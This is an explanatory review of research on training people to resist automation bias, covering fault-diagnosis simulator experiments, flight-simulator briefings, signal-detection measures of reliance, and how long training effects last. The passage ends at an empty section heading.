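# Training people against automation bias: what works and how long it lasts

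## Automation bias and the idea of training against it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to assume that nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, although the evidence to catch the error is available. The aid may be an autopilot, an alarm, a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, or a chatbot. Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by training engineering students, pilots, doctors and people who use chatbots.

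### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

AutoCAMS, for example, is a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator monitors subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, which normally run themselves. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. A red master alarm then comes on, a clock starts counting, and an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis. In the most automated version, AFIRA also carries out the repair as soon as the operator confirms. Before accepting the diagnosis, the operator can check it against the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs on the same screen. Each takes one mouse click to open and stays visible for ten seconds, and two to four readings settle most cases. Meanwhile, the operator has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and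 click on a "communication link" icon whenever it appears, about twice a minute.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students this role. After five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, AFIRA gave a wrong one. The fault it named occurs with a standard nitrogen flow, but the actual flow was much lower, which indicated a different fault. Three students opened all the readings they needed, including the nitrogen flow, but still confirmed AFIRA's diagnosis and then told the researchers that the flow had been at its standard level.

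The researchers stopped the simulation at that point to question the students. When the simulation runs normally, a wrong repair takes sixty seconds and fixes nothing. The alarm stays red, and the operator has to stabilize the subsystem manually until the correct repair order is sent.

Lack of skill does not explain the mistake. The students had spent about four hours learning to find faults without AFIRA, and only those who passed a test the next day went on to the experiment. The researchers had also told them that AFIRA was reliable but imperfect and they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

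This kind of fault was not too hard to find, either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the experiment with the 88 students again, along with a second in which 14 of 56 students worked without any aid. Of those 14, 13 correctly identified the fault that AFIRA later misdiagnosed for the others. Of the 42 students who used AFIRA, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Everyone had access to the same gauges, so the aid's suggestion probably explains the difference.

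### The terms, applied to the case

A student who confirms the wrong diagnosis makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice from an aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. AFIRA raises alarms as well as diagnosing faults, so an operator may make this error if a valve blocks and AFIRA gives no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, staged both situations in one session. Among their 23 students, those who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. The sample is small, but the result is a first hint that a course may have to treat the two errors separately.

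Complacency means checking or monitoring an aid less than the task requires, whether or not an error results. An operator who confirms twenty correct diagnoses without looking at the gauges is complacent each time, even though every confirmation is correct. Manzey and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Almost all the students who had never experienced a failure of AFIRA neglected some of their checks, but only a minority of them went on to follow the wrong diagnosis.

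To call anyone complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking is enough. For each fault, the Berlin group worked out which readings an operator must see to verify a diagnosis, then counted the share that each student opened. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid looked at fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, yet kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. They were growing complacent if the standard includes all the useful readings, but if it includes only the necessary ones, they had learned to check efficiently.

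Mosier and Skitka, whom Reichenbach and colleagues credit with the concept of automation bias, described it in 1996 as using an aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Overreliance is a broader term for accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, whether or not any available information contradicts it. If the gauges in AutoCAMS were broken, a student who confirmed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis would still be overrelying on it, but this would not be automation bias, and practice in reading gauges would not help.

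Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an aid's output when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called the neglect of automation "disuse" and said that false alarms commonly cause it. In AutoCAMS, a student would be underrelying on AFIRA if they saw one bad diagnosis and overruled its good ones from then on.

A student taught to ignore AFIRA would make no commission errors but would probably make more wrong repairs overall. In the experiment with 56 students, AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. On those 18 faults, students with the aid chose the correct repair at the first attempt almost every time, and students without it did so about 91% of the time. These averages imply roughly 0.4 wrong first repairs per person with the aid, including the fault on which it misled 18 people, and about 1.7 without it. This comparison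 treats every wrong repair as equally serious, which may not be true in a cockpit or a hospital.

### Three ways to fail

Eleven of the 88 students followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, and they went wrong at different points. Reichenbach and colleagues recorded every mouse click and asked each student, right after the decision, which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

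Six of the eleven had not looked at all of the evidence, which is plain complacency. The researchers suggest that each correct diagnosis from the aid raises people's trust, so they put less effort into checking. They add that because the aid is nearly always right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which encourages people to skip the next one. The study's data only partly support this explanation, since students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses erred no more often than students who had seen five.

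Four of the eleven had opened all the readings they needed but had not taken them in. Three of them were the students who remembered a standard nitrogen flow, and the fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings he had opened. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one of the eleven had seen the contradiction, could report it, and still followed AFIRA, and he could give no clear reason for doing so.

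Eleven people is a small sample, and a questionnaire given afterwards cannot fully separate students who never took in a reading from those who forgot it or misremembered it to fit their decision. Two findings make the inattention explanation more believable. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar gaps in recall. In the experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues also measured how long people spent on each reading. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted AFIRA, but the 18 who missed it spent no longer per reading than they had on ordinary faults, even though 11 of them had opened every reading they needed. Someone who noticed the conflict and decided to trust AFIRA anyway would presumably have slowed down a little.

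The share of failures that involve incomplete checking varies a good deal between experiments. In Bahner and colleagues' session, about four in five of the students who followed a false diagnosis had left some of the checking undone. In the experiment with 56 students, 7 of 18 had. Any estimate of what training could achieve depends on this share, because people who skip checks need different lessons from people who complete them and still follow the false diagnosis.

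Failure to check the readings seems the easiest to change. A course can teach people which readings matter and in what order to open them, and it can persuade them that the aid will eventually be wrong. But the AutoCAMS students already knew which readings to open, so the six probably lacked a reason to spend effort on that particular fault while under time pressure and with two other tasks to do.

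Trainees who look at a reading without taking it in are a harder problem for a trainer. These students were doing what the instructions asked, and an instructor who counted their clicks would have passed them. Urging them to check more might produce more clicks without getting them to take in more. A course would have to change what happens during the check, for instance by having trainees state, before they open the gauge, what it should show if the aid is right, or by letting them practise on readings that contradict the aid. Both methods would need to be tested.

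Discounting depends on how much weight a person gives the aid against other evidence, and a course could address it by teaching the aid's error rate or giving feedback on past decisions. Such training could have helped little in AutoCAMS, where one student in 88 failed this way. Discounting may matter more where the evidence is ambiguous. The AutoCAMS readings unambiguously contradicted the false diagnosis, but a doctor who sets aside a faint doubt because the software is usually right may be reasoning well.

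### What training can try to change

Attempts to train people against automation bias come in five kinds:

- Instruction tells people that the bias exists, or how often the aid errs and on what.
- Failure exposure lets trainees meet errors of the aid during practice, so that the first wrong diagnosis in real work is not the first they have ever seen.
- Feedback tells people after a decision whether it was right, or whether they followed or rejected the aid wrongly.
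- Training in monitoring one's own thinking, which teachers of medicine in particular have taken up, supplies mental rules that make a person stop and consider alternatives before settling on an answer.
- Training in checking teaches the means of verification, such as which gauge to open or how to look up what other sources say about a chatbot's claim.

The AutoCAMS students had received a warning about the aid and thorough practice in reading the gauges, but 18 of the 42 with an aid in the smaller experiment still followed the wrong diagnosis. That is discouraging for instruction and for training in checking, but it does not show that either was useless. Every student with an aid got the warning, so nobody knows how many would have erred without it.

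All five are meant to change the person, but it is also possible to change the interface or the workload. A designer could keep the gauges always visible, or block the repair until the operator has opened the ones relevant to the diagnosis. An employer could give the minute-by-minute logging to somebody else. These changes do not depend on people remembering a course, but they protect people only at workstations that have them. Training, if it works, still helps when a person moves to a different aid, and it is often the only option for people who have no say in the software they use.

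Redesigning the automation is not certain to work either. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of AFIRA: one gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried the actions out. When the diagnosis was wrong, 43%, 50% and 36% of students followed it, respectively, and the differences were not significant. Leaving more of the work to the operator therefore showed no clear benefit, although with 14 students per group the study could have missed a moderate one.

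### The case against training

The best-known verdict on training is pessimistic. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, and stated in their abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They wrote that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

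Their explanation supports the claim more strongly than a list of failed experiments would. They traced both phenomena largely to attention. If that is right, a person can know about automation bias, believe the warning, and still glance at a nitrogen gauge without taking in the value because the carbon dioxide log is due. What the person learned in a course would then help little at that moment.

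The word "prevented" can be read strictly. A course that halved the number of commission errors would not have prevented automation bias, but most hospitals and airlines would still be glad to have it. In the experiment with the 88 students, published in the same year as the review, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey himself suggested that direct experience of an aid's failures may be an effective countermeasure. The two statements are compatible if the review means only that no training eliminates the bias. If it means that training has no worthwhile effect, the failure-exposure experiments are evidence against it, at least for the few hours they covered.

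## What would count as a lasting reduction

A course on automation bias succeeds if the people who took it accept fewer of an automated aid's wrong answers than similar people who did not take it, and still accept about as many of its right ones. For the reduction to count as lasting, both results must still hold after a delay and on cases that were not practised in the course.

### Telling right advice from wrong

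Anyone can accept fewer wrong answers by accepting fewer answers. To separate this from better judgment, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to analyse how people respond to right and wrong AI advice. It measures discrimination with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

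d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 36% becomes about −0.36. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they accept nearly all advice or nearly none.

Suppose that, before training, a person accepts 95% of an aid's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Training A makes the person more suspicious of all advice, while training B teaches them to recognise the wrong advice.

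| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | 89.5% |
| After training A | 84% | 36% | 1.35 | 82.0% |
| After training B | 95% | 36% | 2.00 | 91.9% |

The last column assumes that the aid is right 90% of the time, and that rejecting its advice gives a correct decision when the advice is wrong and a mistake when it is right. In 1,000 decisions before training, the person correctly accepts 855 pieces of advice (95% of 900) and correctly rejects 40 (40% of 100). After training A, the figures are 756 and 64, and after training B, they are 855 and 64.

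If a study measured only the share of wrong advice people accepted, the two courses would look equally good. But training A makes decisions worse even though it lowers automation bias, because this aid's advice is right 90% of the time. A person who accepted all of it would be correct eight percentage points more often than someone who took training A.

Training A would make people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Per 1,000 decisions, it prevents 24 wrong acceptances and adds 99 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may be true where a wrong acceptance means missing a cancer and a wrong rejection means an unnecessary second scan.

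A higher d′ does not guarantee better decisions either. If a course left people accepting 80% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, d′ would rise to about 1.88, but accuracy with the same aid would fall to 80.5%. Readers therefore need to know both acceptance rates and how often the aid is right in real use. The assumption that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer holds when there are only two possible answers, but an AutoCAMS operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among several faults.

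Experiments have found something like training A's trade-off. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from a chatbot. Some people saw the plain advice, and others saw it with a warning to verify it, with its uncertain words highlighted, or without an explicit final answer. These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, including when it was good. Only the warning improved people's choices about when to rely on the chatbot, and only on the logic questions.

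In some settings, people already reject too much AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those shares give a d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of only about 0.4, although this leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so a course that made these people more suspicious would probably have made them less accurate.

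### How long after the course

Most of the evidence comes from single-session studies. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually measure accuracy and reliance immediately after people encounter the countermeasure, so it is impossible to tell whether the effect lasts. Many of these countermeasures are prompts built into the software, but the objection applies equally to training courses. A person who heard about an aid's errors twenty minutes ago still has the lesson in mind and has had little time to see the aid be right again.

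Testing people in the same session as the training can still help rule out courses, since a course that changes nothing within the hour is unlikely to change much in a month. A test after a week is harder because people must remember the lesson amid other work and without the instructor. Some studies test people between these two points, such as Clerc et al. (2026), which tested French pupils aged 13 to 15 two days after a two-hour workshop on using AI.

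In practice, the effect of training often needs to last for months. If an operator sees one diagnosis a day from an aid that errs once in 200 diagnoses, the first error after the course will come, on average, more than six months later. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed studies of training against biases in general and required a test at least two weeks after the training. They conceded that this was not a strict standard and suggested that studies should last at least a year to be relevant to practical use.

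What people do during the delay also matters. A test after a month away from the aid mainly measures memory, while a test after a month of daily work with an aid that is nearly always right also measures whether people still apply the training after repeated evidence that checking was unnecessary. Retention figures from the two situations are not interchangeable, and the second is closer to work in a control room or clinic.

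### How far from the practised cases

Transfer also comes in degrees. Suppose a trainee in AutoCAMS has practised catching one wrong diagnosis, in which AFIRA confused two faults in the nitrogen supply. The nearest test is a new case, such as a wrong diagnosis in the oxygen system. A new type of failure, such as a blocked valve that AFIRA misses, is further away. A new aid, with a different display and different weaknesses, is further still, and a new field is the furthest, as when the same person asks a chatbot about a medicine.

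Training can reduce automation bias in situations like those practised but fail in less similar ones. If trainees learn that a particular nitrogen reading exposes a particular mistake by AFIRA, that knowledge is useful until the manufacturer updates the software. Learning to predict what a gauge should show before opening it could also help them with other aids, if they remember to do it there.

Korteling and colleagues counted transfer only when training changed behaviour under different and realistic conditions, measured without people's knowledge. Tests that used new items of the same sort did not count. Only one of the 12 studies in their review met this standard, which is stricter than some employers need. A hospital that uses a single program to read scans would need transfer only to new scans and new kinds of error, but people who use chatbots need broader transfer because they often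 change products and subjects.

Another possible test is to measure people's judgement without the aid. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint that proposes a model of how people learn while using AI, defines its outcome as correctly judging new claims on unpractised topics, months later and without the assistant. This is a good measure of what people have learned about evaluating evidence, but it can't detect automation bias, which only appears when there is an aid to follow. AutoCAMS students who could find faults on their own still showed the bias when they had an aid.

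### Fading and catching up

The effect of a course is the difference between people who took it and people who did not, so it can shrink either because the trained group gets worse or because the untrained group improves. Suppose that untrained people accept 60% of an aid's wrong advice and trained people accept 36%, an effect of 24 percentage points. If the trained group drifts back to 60% over three months, the training has faded. If the trained group stays at 36% and the untrained group also falls to 36%, the effect has disappeared even though the trained group has kept its improvement.

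Education researchers have studied this problem for longer. In *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020) describe a preschool mathematics programme that researchers assigned at random among 30 American schools with 834 pupils. By the end of preschool, pupils in the programme were 0.63 standard deviations ahead of the control group. About 40% of that lead remained at the end of first grade, and almost none by fourth grade. Both groups kept improving through first grade, but the control group improved faster. By contrast, in a review of 23 evaluations of training to raise IQ that Bailey and colleagues cite, the effect shrank mainly because the trained children's scores fell.

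Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* argues that it is not good news when the control group catches up with the trained group, even though everyone ends up better. In a randomised trial, the control group shows what would have happened to the trained group without the training, so once the two are level, the trained group is where it would have been anyway.

For automation bias, this argument is right about the later period, but it omits the time before the untrained group caught up. Untrained people usually catch up by experiencing a failure of the aid, as the control group did after a single failure in one AutoCAMS experiment. That lesson takes a few minutes in a simulator, but in an aircraft the first failure may kill people, so a course that prevented only that first error would be worth having. Catching up probably also takes longer outside the laboratory,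 where no experimenter schedules the failures.

Untrained people may also learn from trained colleagues. If half the doctors on a ward take a course and tell the others about it, the difference between the two groups will understate the course's effect. One remedy is to assign whole wards, rather than individual doctors, to the training. Every study should also report each group's results at each date, because a shrinking difference could mean either that the trained group got worse or that the untrained group improved.

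### Faults in the experiments

The most basic fault is having no untrained comparison group. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged claims better while talking to an AI, but that their accuracy without it fell over four weeks. Trattner notes that the study had no comparison group, so the decline could come from boredom, harder items or dependence on the AI. Scores can also improve without training. In one study that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, people who had watched an unrelated video showed less bias eight weeks later than right after the video. In a trial of physicians, all the participants had taken AI training, so the trial cannot show what the training changed.

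People who have just had a lesson on AI errors can guess that some of the AI answers they are then asked to judge will be wrong, so they will check more than they would on an ordinary working day. Comparing them with an untrained group does not remove this problem, because only the trained group has had the hint. Experimenters can reduce it by giving both groups the same warning, or by hiding the test in a task that seems unrelated to the course.

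Many experiments also make the aid wrong far too often. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave secondary-school students maths puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. Frequent errors let researchers measure the response to wrong advice precisely, but they also let people score better by becoming more suspicious of all advice. With an aid that is right half the time, training A from the example above would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 74.0%. The training stops helping once the aid is right more than about 69% of the time, so it could raise accuracy in the laboratory and lower it at work.

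The opposite choice is to stage one critical failure per person, as the AutoCAMS experiments did with AFIRA's wrong diagnosis. This is more realistic, and it tests people before an error has made them wary. But each person then accepts either all or none of the wrong advice, and z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. To correct for this, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of cases before computing each share. With one failure, however, the result still depends almost entirely on a single decision, so the method can compare groups but is a poor measure of any individual. A student who accepted 18 right diagnoses would have a d′ of about 2.6 after rejecting the one wrong diagnosis, and about 1.3 after accepting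 it.

A single failure also spoils later tests of the same people, because an untrained group that has encountered a wrong diagnosis in the first test no longer counts as untrained. A researcher who wants results after a week and after three months therefore needs different people for each date, which doubles the number of participants.

Few studies have the resources for that, and many are already too small. Suppose a course halved the share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 75 people in each group if the share started at 43%, as in the AutoCAMS experiment with 56 students, and about 340 if it started at 12.5%, as in the one with 88.

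## Telling people about automation bias and an aid's error rate

The cheapest course is a few sentences spoken before the work begins. Briefings of this kind often run four messages together, although each should change something different:

- "This aid can fail" should correct the belief that the aid is perfect.
- "People tend to over-trust aids" concerns the listener rather than the machine. It should make people doubt their own sense that a check is unnecessary this time.
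- "Verify every time" prescribes an action, whatever the person believes about the aid.
- "This aid is right 90% of the time" should improve calibration, the match between how reliable a person thinks an aid is and how reliable it is.

The messages can work against each other. Someone who learns that an aid is right 99% of the time also learns that 99 checks in 100 will find nothing, which is a reason not to verify every time. People also can't tell from any of the four messages which answers are wrong, so someone who hears them but doesn't check can only become more suspicious of all the aid's advice.

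### Students who knew that the aid could fail

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. These students learned beforehand that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

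Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

As in AutoCAMS, there was no comparison group that used an aid without being warned. But the experiment does rule out the explanation that students made errors because they believed the aid was perfect. Afterwards, they estimated on average that it had announced about 81% of events and given correct instructions about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94% for both. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so telling them its real error rate would have raised their opinion of it.

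Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions did make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite, that those who found the aid most reliable erred least, but the sign of the correlation contradicts this. Catching errors may have lowered the students' opinion of the aid, rather than a low opinion helping them catch errors. They gave their estimates after the flights, and someone who obeyed a wrong instruction without noticing would not have counted it as wrong.

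Commission errors had a stronger correlation, 0.66, with agreeing that the aid allowed the student to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students may have understood that the aid could fail and still relied on it to monitor the instruments. If so, a warning about reliability would not change that. Assigning people the responsibility may not change it either, since Skitka notes that the errors occurred even when participants had learned in training that all decisions were primarily theirs.

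### Explaining the bias to students, alone and in pairs

Skitka compared three briefings in a second experiment with the same simulator. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, making 96 crews. All of them were told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the instruments were always accurate. A third of the crews were also told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third that they must check every instruction. The remaining crews were told that they must check every instruction and were also taught about automation bias. They learned that people tend to rely too much on aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that monitoring the instruments without waiting for the aid helps to prevent these errors.

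After five minutes of practice, each crew flew four flights on which the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, plus an explanation of the bias | 2.59 |

Crews that heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than crews told only that they could check. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six and did not differ significantly between the briefings. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on this kind of training, also reports that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

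The result for commission errors is less certain than the NASA report suggests. The report gives an F statistic, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, of 12.80. But its means and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8 if each briefing went to 32 crews. The published figure is close to the numerator of that fraction, so it may be a mistake. With the lower value, the explanation still led to fewer errors than "you can check", and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The report also calls the explanation's advantage over "you must check" significant, but that difference does not reach the 5% level, and the data are consistent with anything from 1.6 fewer errors to 0.2 more.

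Only the comparison with "you must check" isolates what the explanation added. The experiment supports the whole package better than any single message in it. It also does not establish Skitka's conclusion that the order to verify was useless. Crews that received the order made half an error fewer than those that did not, and the sample was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. Half the crews also saw "Verify" on the screen with every instruction, which made no significant difference.

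If the explanation worked, nobody knows which part of it did. Students may have recognised the tendency in themselves and resisted it. Or, more simply, the briefing may have helped because it described the same errors the researchers were about to stage. A student who has just heard that people follow an aid even when the gauges contradict it knows what to look for over the next half-hour. A researcher could separate these two possibilities by giving one group the two error descriptions without mentioning human bias.

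Skitka also reports only the three groups' errors, not how often they followed the aid's correct instructions. Some of the drop in commission errors may therefore have come from people distrusting the aid in general, rather than getting better at telling when it was wrong.

### Why the unannounced events were harder

Students could catch a wrong instruction with one glance at the relevant gauge when the instruction appeared. When the aid didn't announce an event, nothing prompted them to look, and a gauge that went into the red returned to normal by itself after ten seconds. They therefore had to keep scanning the instruments while they steered. The explanation included this advice, but students had to remember it continually rather than only when the aid gave an instruction.

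Students without an aid scanned for the events while doing the same steering task and missed almost none, so workload alone cannot explain the omissions by students who had one. The aid apparently changed how those students used their attention, and the briefing did not reverse the change.

The explanation may have reduced omission errors a little. With 32 crews per briefing, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 1.3 errors, two-thirds of the average. If the explanation had prevented half of the omissions, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

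Students working in pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. The co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the instruments, and also worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events independently, both will miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 out of six. The experiment should have detected an improvement that large. The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots, or each student may have left some of the monitoring to the other, which psychologists call social loafing.

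NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. The experiment used only two-person crews, so it cannot show whether a second pilot helps.

These results support part of what *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims about training and instructions. Crews that heard the full explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions a few minutes later, so the briefing did not prevent the bias entirely. But commission errors did fall, and the evidence on omission errors is too weak to show that instruction cannot reduce them. Skitka called the training results "preliminary encouraging". She tested the students in the same session as the briefing and only on the kinds of error it had described, so the experiment provides no evidence that the effect lasts or carries over to other kinds of error.

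### Putting a number on it

People can use a stated error rate sensibly when they can see all the evidence. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer displays a message that engine 1 is on fire and should be turned off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students made 18 choices between the two engines. For each choice, Skitka told them how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50%), how often the gauges were right (the same three values), and whether an airport was near.

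The students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and on average they favoured neither the computer nor the gauges. But their scores formed two clusters. Students in one cluster sided with the computer in about two-thirds of their choices, and students in the other did so in about one-third. Skitka took this as a sign that some people prefer automation and others prefer gauges.

The design suggests a milder reading. Many of these students may have used the percentages perfectly and differed only when the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would side with the computer in 12 choices if they broke ties in its favour and in six if they broke ties in favour of the gauges, which matches the two clusters exactly.

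Skitka concluded that people in the simulator made commission errors because they did not look at the other evidence, not because they saw it and gave it too little weight. The AutoCAMS interviews support this, since only one of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had noticed the contradiction. The written scenario, however, told students what the gauges showed, so they needed no effort to find out, and it gave them nothing else to attend to. Telling people an aid's error rate in a briefing does not recreate those conditions at work.

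An aid's error rate also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong decision. In another scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed. They followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in 31% when it reported that all was well. Skitka called this a bias toward action. For many of the choices, it was arguably good judgment. Suppose there is a 50% chance of overheating beforehand, and an alarm that is right 80% of the time contradicts an all-clear that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is still roughly a 30% chance that the reactor is overheating, which may well justify cutting off some customers' electricity for a few hours.

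A single accuracy figure can hide which errors an aid makes. If one case in ten contains a fault, a broken alarm that never sounds is right 90% of the time. Someone told only the 90% figure would not know that the alarm misses every fault. To guard against both omission and commission errors, people need to know at least how many faults the aid misses and how many of its warnings are wrong.

### When experience disagrees with the briefing

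The pilots in the engine scenario were told the computer's reliability, while the students in the flight simulator had to learn it from what they saw and underestimated it by about twelve percentage points. People can respond differently to a probability that is described to them than to one they experience, which researchers call a description-experience gap. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to warnings about phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal information.

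An accurate briefing on an aid's error rate will often seem wrong at first. If an aid is right 90% of the time and users are told so, about 35% of them will see no errors in their first ten cases, and 26% will see two or more. The first group has reason to think the trainer was too cautious, and the second group has reason to think the trainer overstated the aid's accuracy. Users need far more than ten cases before their own experience is a better guide than the briefing, but they see those cases and never see the data behind the stated figure.

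*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which American university students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

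The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. Presumably an error with a known cause looks like an exception, so people stop counting it as evidence about the aid. The explanation therefore helps people who would otherwise reject an aid that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time. An explanation that persuades them to always follow the aid raises their accuracy by ten percentage points if the aid is right 90% of the time, but lowers it by ten points if the aid is right only 70% of the time.

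An explanation is therefore most likely to backfire when it excuses errors without helping people recognise them. "The aid sometimes confuses shadows with people" is useful to a viewer who can see a shadow in the slide and look again. "The software has difficulty with some images" could explain any error, so it doesn't help the viewer predict which images the aid will get wrong. Before adding an explanation to a course, a trainer could test whether people who have heard it can identify the cases where the aid will fail. If they can't, the explanation may only be making them more forgiving of its errors.

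### Warnings for people who use chatbots

Warnings and short lessons for the general public have to work for people who don't have a panel of accurate gauges to check an aid against. The warning that Bo and colleagues tested may have helped with logic questions but not with the jar of beans because people can work through a logic question again, but can check an estimate of the beans only by making another. The warning also appeared next to the advice, so people didn't have to remember it from a course.

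Telling people about an aid's errors may not reduce overreliance, even when they could in principle check its answers. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on AI did not reduce secondary-school students' overreliance on wrong ChatGPT advice about maths puzzles. A student can check the advice by solving the puzzle, but this is hardest for the students who most need help. Telling them that the chatbot makes mistakes gives them a reason to doubt its answer but doesn't help them find the right one.

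## Practising with an aid that fails

In the AutoCAMS experiments with 56 and 88 students, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, AFIRA. All of them had heard that it could fail, but only two had ever seen it misdiagnose a fault. A briefing doesn't give trainees that experience, but failure exposure does, by having the aid fail during practice.

The Berlin group tested this in three AutoCAMS experiments, which followed roughly the same steps:

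1. Students learn to find and repair faults without AFIRA. Without this skill, they could not recognise a failure of the aid.
2. The experimenter introduces AFIRA and warns everyone that it can fail and that they should check it.
3. Everyone works with AFIRA. For about half the students it works perfectly, and for the others it fails once or more without notice.
4. The students who meet a failure find out about it, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, because a reading drifts out of range, or because the experimenter tells them.
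5. After a run of correct work, AFIRA fails for everyone, and the researchers count how many students catch it.

Everyone hears the same warning, so the comparison shows what experience adds to it. But the shared warning doesn't fully solve the problem that trained people expect a test, because a student who has seen AFIRA fail has more reason than the others to think that the researchers have planned more failures.

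### False diagnoses during practice

The earliest of the three experiments had 24 participants. Some saw false diagnoses during practice, while the others only heard the warning. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, those who had seen false diagnoses checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test that followed, but they did not look at the gauges any more often while AFIRA was reporting no fault. They had learned to verify a diagnosis, but apparently not to look for faults that the aid might miss.

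Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the people in this experiment, five out of 24, still followed wrong advice (a commission error). That is too few errors to show whether the practice prevented any. If each group had 12 people, even a split of four errors to one could easily have come about by chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that failure exposure changes how people check, but evidence that it changes how often they make errors has to come from the two later experiments.

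### Missed faults during practice

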